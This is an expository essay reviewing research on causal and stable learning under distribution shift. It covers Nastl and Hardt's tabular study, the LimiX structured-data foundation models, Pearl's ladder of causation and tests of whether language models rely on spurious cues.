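StableNet's gains depend on the quality of the ordinary network it was compared with. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz examined this problem in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, a large comparison of methods for keeping image classifiers accurate on new kinds of images. Nastl and Hardt (2024) report in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* that no method in the comparison, including two with causal motivations, systematically beat ordinary training. StableNet came too late to be included, but the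 result makes a lead over one ordinary network weaker evidence.

Nastl and Hardt tested the causal claim on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen came from the benchmark that Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. Each task uses structured data, meaning a table with a row per case and a column per variable, and splits naturally into domains, such as groups of people. Using published research and a doctor's advice, Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by their relation to the outcome. For diabetes, they started with 25 features. They labelled four as clearly causal (education, former smoking, sex and marital status) and 17, including those four, as arguably causal. They labelled another six, such as high blood pressure and high cholesterol, as effects of the disease.

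They then trained many kinds of model on each set of features, giving each method 50 rounds of tuning, and tested them on a domain held out from training. In all 16 tasks, models using every feature were more accurate than those using only causal features in both the old and new domains, and their accuracy fell no more between domains. Adding features that are effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. Special causal training methods did about as well as standard models restricted to causal features, and algorithms that search for causes either failed to run or chose features that were no better.

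Those results do not refute the mathematics. Nastl and Hardt set out the usual guarantee, which is that a model built on all the direct causes has the parameters

$$\theta^{\text{causal}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\,\sup_{Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ell(Y,f_\theta(X))\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error and $Q$ ranges over every distribution that someone could produce by setting the features from outside. So the causal model does best in the worst case, and the worst case may never come. In the dog example, with shape right 80% of the time, the grass rule stays ahead until grass agrees with the label in fewer than 80% of the later photos. At 85% a developer would still do better with grass. Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern in simulated data, where causal features won only under strong shifts.

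The guarantee also requires the data to include every direct cause. That is unlikely when the researchers could confidently name only five causes among the 7,491 features of an intensive-care dataset. When causes are missing, other features help by serving as proxies for them.

A reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), points out that several of the "causal" features had an unstable relation to the outcome, while some non-causal ones were stable. It concludes that Nastl and Hardt's study shows the assumptions of causal generalization failing, and does not test whether causal features generalize better when those assumptions hold. That is a fair description, and close to what Nastl and Hardt say themselves, but it is little help to a developer, who has to work with the features that exist. Neither paper tests Cui's reweighting directly, but Nastl and Hardt's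 results weaken the more general idea that developers should prefer causal features because they generalize better.

### The shifts that occur in practice

The theory of reweighting covers only covariate shift, which Xu and colleagues call "the most common" kind. Two years later, Cui co-wrote *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations. It found instead that shifts in $P(Y\mid X)$, the relation between the recorded features and the outcome, were the most prevalent.

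The team later expanded the work to eight datasets, 172 pairs of training and later data, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised August 2025), the expanded version, again found that shifts in $P(Y\mid X)$ were the most common. The team also tested distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for the worst case among distributions close to the training data. The robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of underlying model and its settings mattered more than how the developer defined the range of distributions to guard against.

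This finding is a serious problem for reweighting, because weights that depend only on the features don't change $P(Y\mid X)$. It is less serious for Cui's belief that causes are stable. In the example of the two invented hospitals, a table that included income but not treatments would show a shift in $P(Y\mid X)$, even though the treatments worked equally well at both. The causes may therefore be stable even when $P(Y\mid X)$ shifts, and in that case the developer needs the missing data more than a new algorithm.

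### From reweighting to heterogeneity

The outline of Cui's 2024 course in Portugal puts invariance at the core of stable learning and presents causality as its foundation. Its example of a causal method is feature decorrelation, which is the aim of reweighting. The outline also lists the "drawbacks in practice" of invariant learning as a topic without specifying them, but earlier papers from his group had identified some. Kuang and colleagues objected that methods which look for invariant relations across several datasets depend on how diverse those datasets are, and cannot deal with a shift that none of them contains. Zhang and colleagues added that many such methods need someone to label the domains, or assume that the domains are of similar size.

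The course offers data heterogeneity as another route to invariance. The reading list includes two papers on it that Cui co-wrote, *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* and *Measure the Predictive Heterogeneity*, as well as the study of tabular shifts. The developer looks within a dataset for subgroups in which the relations differ. Suppose 80 of 100 training photos come from the collector who likes dogs on grass and 20 from the one who prefers the opposite. The grass rule is right for 74% of all the photos, but for 90% of the first collector's and only 10% of the second's. Shape is right for 80% of each collector's photos. The developer can see from this split that grass is unreliable, without needing a theory of what a dog is.

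If nobody recorded who took which photo, an algorithm has to split the photos into groups itself, and the photos alone do not determine how. Sorting them by whether grass gave the right answer would make grass look unstable, while sorting them by whether shape did would make shape look unstable. Choosing between these splits requires something beyond the photos, such as the date, the place or an assumption about what kinds of subgroup are plausible.

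Heterogeneity can also help a developer decide how to respond to a shift. Liu and colleagues argue that different shifts call for different responses, some of them operational rather than algorithmic. For instance, if a survival model fails mainly for poor patients at one hospital, the hospital might start recording their treatments or collect more cases like theirs before anyone changes the training method.

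## The argument in the era of large language models

Cui first made his argument about models that learn one task from one dataset. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model, a network that learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text and can then attempt almost any task people can describe in words. Cui has responded mainly by building a different kind of large model, for structured data. He is chief scientist of StableAI (稳准智能 in Chinese), which released the model LimiX with Tsinghua in 2025 and a much larger one, LimiX-2, in September 2026.

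Commenting on the second launch in ifeng's *中国团队发布LimiX-2，结构化数据基础模型登顶国际榜单* (2026) ("Chinese Team Releases LimiX-2, Structured-Data Foundation Model Tops International Rankings"), he said the team would keep improving the model's understanding of causal relations between variables and help AI move "from prediction to decision-making". His 2022 article with Athey had moved in the opposite direction, from decisions to prediction. In the 2026 comment, he did not mention language models or hallucination, their tendency to invent facts.

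Kun Kuang, Cui's co-author on the early reweighting papers, and three others criticized language models more directly in a tutorial at CNCC 2025, a Chinese computing congress. They call language models correlation learners too, because training teaches the models which words tend to occur together. They show three wrong answers from a 2024 survey. In the first, a model was told that Mr Huang's secretary entered the men's changing room and assumed that the secretary was a woman. Kuang and colleagues attribute this error to words that often occur together. The second answer treated 2.11 as larger than 2.9, as it would be for software versions. The third gave a deadline for the 2024 edition of ICCV, a conference held only in odd years. Kuang and colleagues blame this hallucination on selection bias.

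According to one of their slides, causal methods cope with change by relying on what stays constant, while large models rely on training with a great deal of data. The second approach can work. If a model trains on equal numbers of photos from the two collectors in the dog example, grass predicts the right answer only half the time and is no longer a useful cue. But pooling data removes only correlations that differ between sources. If nearly all texts about secretaries describe women, adding more such texts will not remove that correlation.

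### Why tables might need their own model

Developers train a foundation model once on broad data and apply it to many tasks. *LimiX* (2025) argues that general intelligence needs three complementary kinds of foundation model, for language, the physical world and structured data. According to the paper, turning a table into text loses units, distances between numbers and the pattern of missing entries. Models of three-dimensional space do not represent business rules or the effects of a specific intervention. The paper also cites surveys from 2024 that found language models weak at predicting from tables without special adaptation.

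This is a good argument against making a language model read a table as if it were prose, but it does not show that general intelligence needs a separate foundation model. A language model can write a program that fits an ordinary statistical model to the table, or use LimiX itself as a tool. NetEase's *AGI新战场谷歌亚马逊巨头激战，杀出个中国LimiX-2赢了又赢* (2026) ("Giants Battle on AGI's New Front, and China's LimiX-2 Wins Again and Again"), a promotional article by the technology outlet QbitAI, makes a more modest case. It points out that language models learn from what people have put into words, whereas many regularities in a factory's temperatures and pressures have never been written down.

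### How LimiX learns

A user gives LimiX a table of past cases (the context), such as 500 patients with known outcomes, and some new rows with blanks. LimiX fills in the blanks without further training. It uses the same operation to predict an outcome, replace a missing blood-pressure reading or generate an artificial patient record.

To teach it this, the team hides 10% to 40% of the cells and trains the model to recover them. Sometimes they hide scattered cells, sometimes an entire column, and sometimes a related block such as a set of laboratory results. The model minimizes

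$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_\theta\left(X_\pi \mid X_{-\pi}, X^{\text{ct}}\right)\right],$$

where $X_\pi$ is the hidden part of a row, $X_{-\pi}$ the visible part and $X^{\text{ct}}$ the context. The loss is low when the model gives the true values a high probability. The team proves that a model that gets every such prediction right, for all sets of hidden cells of a given size, has learned the joint distribution, that is, the distribution of all the variables together. Under further assumptions, hiding more cells at once lets the model learn as much from fewer examples.

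Companies keep most of their tables private, so the team trains on synthetic ones, and this is where causal graphs come in. A program draws values for some starting variables from randomly chosen distributions. It then computes each further variable from its direct causes:

$$X_i=f\left(\{g_{i,k}(X_k)\}_{k\in PA(X_i)},\ \varepsilon_i\right).$$

Here $PA(X_i)$ is the set of direct causes of $X_i$. Each $g$ is a small neural network, a decision tree or an operation that mixes neighbouring rows. The function $f$ combines the results, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The program links many such pieces into a graph whose arrows run from cause to effect and never form a loop.

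It then keeps only some of the variables as columns, so a table may omit a common cause, just as sales figures for ice cream and sunglasses may leave out the season. LimiX's training data presumably contains many confounded correlations.

### Does LimiX carry out the causal programme?

The team describes the ideal prediction as an average over all the causal models $S$ that might have produced the context:

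$$p(X^{\text{te}}\mid X^{\text{ct}})=\int p(S\mid X^{\text{ct}})\,p(X^{\text{te}}\mid S)\,dS,$$

where $X^{\text{te}}$ is the new row. The better a causal model explains the context, the more its prediction counts.

LimiX's training does not require it to distinguish between causal models that produce the same data. Suppose half the patients in a table have an infection, and fever occurs in 80% of them and 20% of the others. Infection might cause fever, or fever might cause infection, and either causal model can produce exactly these figures. A drug that lowers fever would cure infections only if fever caused them, but LimiX would fill in the table's blanks equally well using either model. Data on more variables can sometimes provide evidence for one direction, especially if the real relations resemble those in the synthetic tables, so LimiX may still pick up some knowledge of causes.

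The team's evidence for this begins with an artificial example. When LimiX predicted the outcome, its attention scores, which show how much it draws on each column, fell almost entirely on the outcome itself and its direct causes. But if an outcome has no recorded effects and no hidden common causes, a perfect predictor needs only the direct causes, so a model that had only learned to predict well would favor the same columns. A table that also contained effects, like blood pressure in the diabetes data, would be a harder test.

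*LimiX-2* (2026) reports that the new model's attention can recover a dataset's causal skeleton. A skeleton shows which variables are directly linked but not which one is the cause, so both graphs of infection and fever would have the same skeleton. Zhang Jianlin's *清华团队结构化数据基础模型LimiX-2登顶国际榜单* ("Tsinghua Team's Structured-Data Foundation Model LimiX-2 Tops International Rankings", 2026) gives F1 scores of 0.714, 0.862 and 0.701 for causal discovery on three public datasets. An F1 score combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links that the model finds. If the two shares are equal, a score of 0.714 means that each is about seven in ten.

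According to ifeng, these results are well ahead of those of traditional methods. The article also describes joint modelling as a statistical basis that can be combined with causal assumptions to find skeletons, so someone still has to supply those assumptions.

LimiX departs further from Cui's earlier work on stability. The formula for the ideal prediction assumes that the context and the new row come from the same causal model, which in effect brings back the i.i.d. assumption for each table. Suppose LimiX learns perfectly and its context is the first collector's photos, with columns for shape (right 80% of the time) and grass. For a dog-like shape without grass, it predicts about a 31% chance of a dog, which is correct for that collector's photos. The correct figure for the second collector's photos is about 97%, and LimiX would predict that if its context were labelled photos from the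 second collector instead.

Adapting without retraining is convenient, but stable learning was supposed to need no data from the new setting. LimiX can select the past cases most relevant to a new row, but this selection isn't designed to break the correlations between features. The team reports gains on out-of-distribution prediction, but these may come simply from a better general predictor. That would fit an earlier finding by Cui's group that the choice of model mattered more than robust training methods.

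LimiX therefore replaces most of the causal programme with large-scale pretraining. Causal graphs generate the training tables, but the training objective does not favour causes over other useful predictors. NetEase describes the work as a departure from usual causal research. The LimiX-2 team calls its approach "Contextual Mechanism Networks" and says it shifts from predicting a chosen outcome, $p(y\mid x,D)$, to modelling all the variables together, $p(x,y\mid D)$, where $D$ is the context. But the original LimiX already trained on joint distributions, so the new name at least partly describes an existing method.

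### Test results and the company's interest

The original LimiX came in versions with 16 million and 2 million adjustable weights. The team tested both on 11 collections of datasets, excluding datasets with more than 50,000 training rows from the classification tests. They report that on most of the collections, the larger version was the only model that consistently beat AutoGluon, a system that automatically tries and combines many ordinary models. AutoGluon had ten minutes to search for settings on each dataset.

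LimiX-2 has 400 million weights, 25 times as many as the larger of the original versions. Its results are in Elo ratings, which, as in chess, rank competitors by their results against one another:

| Benchmark | Elo in *LimiX-2* | Elo in launch coverage |
|---|---|---|
| TabArena | 1963 | 1935 |
| TALENT | 1510 | 1506 |
| BCCO | 1439 | 1432 |

*LimiX-2* reports that the model ranks first on all three benchmarks, ahead of AutoGluon and every foundation model in the comparison. The LimiX team created BCCO itself, while other researchers created TabArena and TALENT. These results support the claim that LimiX-2 predicts well from tables, but they do not show that knowledge of causes is the reason.

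StableAI has a commercial interest in these claims, and Cui, as its chief scientist, now has a stake in the view that language models leave a gap for a model like LimiX to fill. Zhang Jianlin reports that the company has strategic agreements with more than 60 customers. The 2025 report announced that all LimiX models were available under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. But according to *LimiX-2M*, the company's web page for the 2-million-weight version, that licence covers only the code, and businesses need the company's authorization to use the trained weights, which researchers may use freely. Google and Amazon have released competing models, and the German software company SAP bought the maker of another, TabPFN, in 2026.

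### Pearl's ladder and the challenge from language models

The best-known argument that correlation learners cannot reason about causes comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causal graphs. He arranges causal questions on a ladder. The lowest rung is association, $P(y\mid x)$, and the next is intervention, $P(y\mid do(x))$. The top rung is counterfactuals, $P(y_x\mid x',y')$, which concern what would have happened if someone had acted differently. In general, data from one rung are not enough to answer questions on a higher one. Pearl concluded around 2018 that deep learning was limited to the lowest rung.

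Wu and Yu (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, argue that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, refuted this criticism. They cite tests in which GPT-4, which had no causal inference engine, scored 97% at judging which of two variables causes the other, 92% on counterfactual questions and 86% on identifying necessary and sufficient causes in short stories. According to Wu and Yu, Pearl said in a September 2023 interview that his earlier view was wrong.

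Their explanation is that Pearl was thinking of data about variables, while language models learn from text that already contains causal knowledge. For example, a medical article may report an experiment in which doctors gave a drug to randomly chosen patients. A model trained on the article learns the result of the intervention without having intervened. Pearl's mathematics still holds, because the model's information did not all come from the lowest rung.

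It also limits how far Cui's argument applies. A language model can learn from correlations between words and still give a correct causal explanation, or useful advice about a decision. A model trained only on one hospital's records has no such source. For those records, Wu and Yu still see a need for explicit causal models, and suggest language models could help draft the causal graphs. They doubt that GPT-4 really understood causes, but allow that causal inference may itself be a very abstract kind of pattern recognition.

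*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* is more critical of the models. It attributes their success to causal knowledge stored during training and calls this shallow reasoning, unlike human reasoning. To distinguish the two, it introduces CausalProbe-2024, a set of questions based on recent texts that were largely new to the models.

Language models trained largely by predicting text have since proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Those proofs were not in any training text, so they are strong evidence against the view that a correlation learner cannot reason. Reinforcement learning may partly explain this success, since it lets a model try out answers, rewards the good ones, and so teaches the model from the results of its own actions. But proofs depend on axioms and logic, which are the same everywhere, so success in mathematics is much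 weaker evidence about whether predictions will hold up when the data change, which is Cui's main worry.

### Do large models still follow spurious cues?

Peng (2026), in *The Adversarial Perturbation and Transmission of Differences*, gives a diagnosis very close to Cui's. Peng replies to optimists that language models still depend heavily on the i.i.d. assumption and can fail when someone makes a small change to the input, and recommends using such changes as a test. For example, a self-driving system might learn to brake for brake lights rather than for pedestrians, and altering the lights would expose the mistake.

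Cui's main worked example is less convincing. Alice puts a harmless antidote in Carol's water, and Bob responds by adding poison. The antidote neutralizes the poison, and Carol survives. GPT-4 answered that Alice was not a necessary cause of Carol's survival, since Bob would not have added the poison without the antidote, and Cui counts this answer as an error.

Let $A=1$ if Alice adds the antidote, $B=1$ if Bob adds the poison, and $W=1$ if the water becomes toxic. Peng's equations are $W=\neg A\wedge B$ and $B=1$, so Bob adds the poison whatever Alice does, and Carol needs the antidote. But on the natural reading of the story, Bob acts only because Alice did. Then $B=A$, so $W=\neg A\wedge A=0$, and Carol survives with or without the antidote. GPT-4's explanation confused "necessary" with "sufficient", but its answer was right by the usual counterfactual test.

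A 2025 experiment by Han, Kuang and others, which Kuang and colleagues summarize, provides better evidence. They built a set of artificial prediction tasks, the Spurious Token Game, around a textbook causal graph in which smoking causes both lung cancer and yellow fingers. A language model had to estimate a person's cancer risk from a list of attributes that included clothing size, which has no bearing on cancer in the game. The model attended to clothing size anyway and gave a different answer when the researchers changed it. This is the same fault as relying on grass, and it is directly relevant to Cui's claim about stability. Because the data are artificial, the experiment cannot show how often this happens in ordinary use.

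The slides also cite an unpublished study of models that link images with text. One of them, CLIP, scored nearly 60 percentage points lower on tests with misleading associations. The slides attribute the drop to a reliance on features such as backgrounds. CLIP dates from 2021, but many larger models that work with both text and images use it, or a closely related model, to process pictures, so they can have the same weaknesses.

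Han and colleagues also tried a remedy called Causal Attention Tuning, which trains a model to give more attention to the words that matter causally. The method uses a language model to pick out those words. It improved results on the artificial tasks and on six general tests, most of them in arithmetic. This supports Cui's belief that causal knowledge can make models more reliable.
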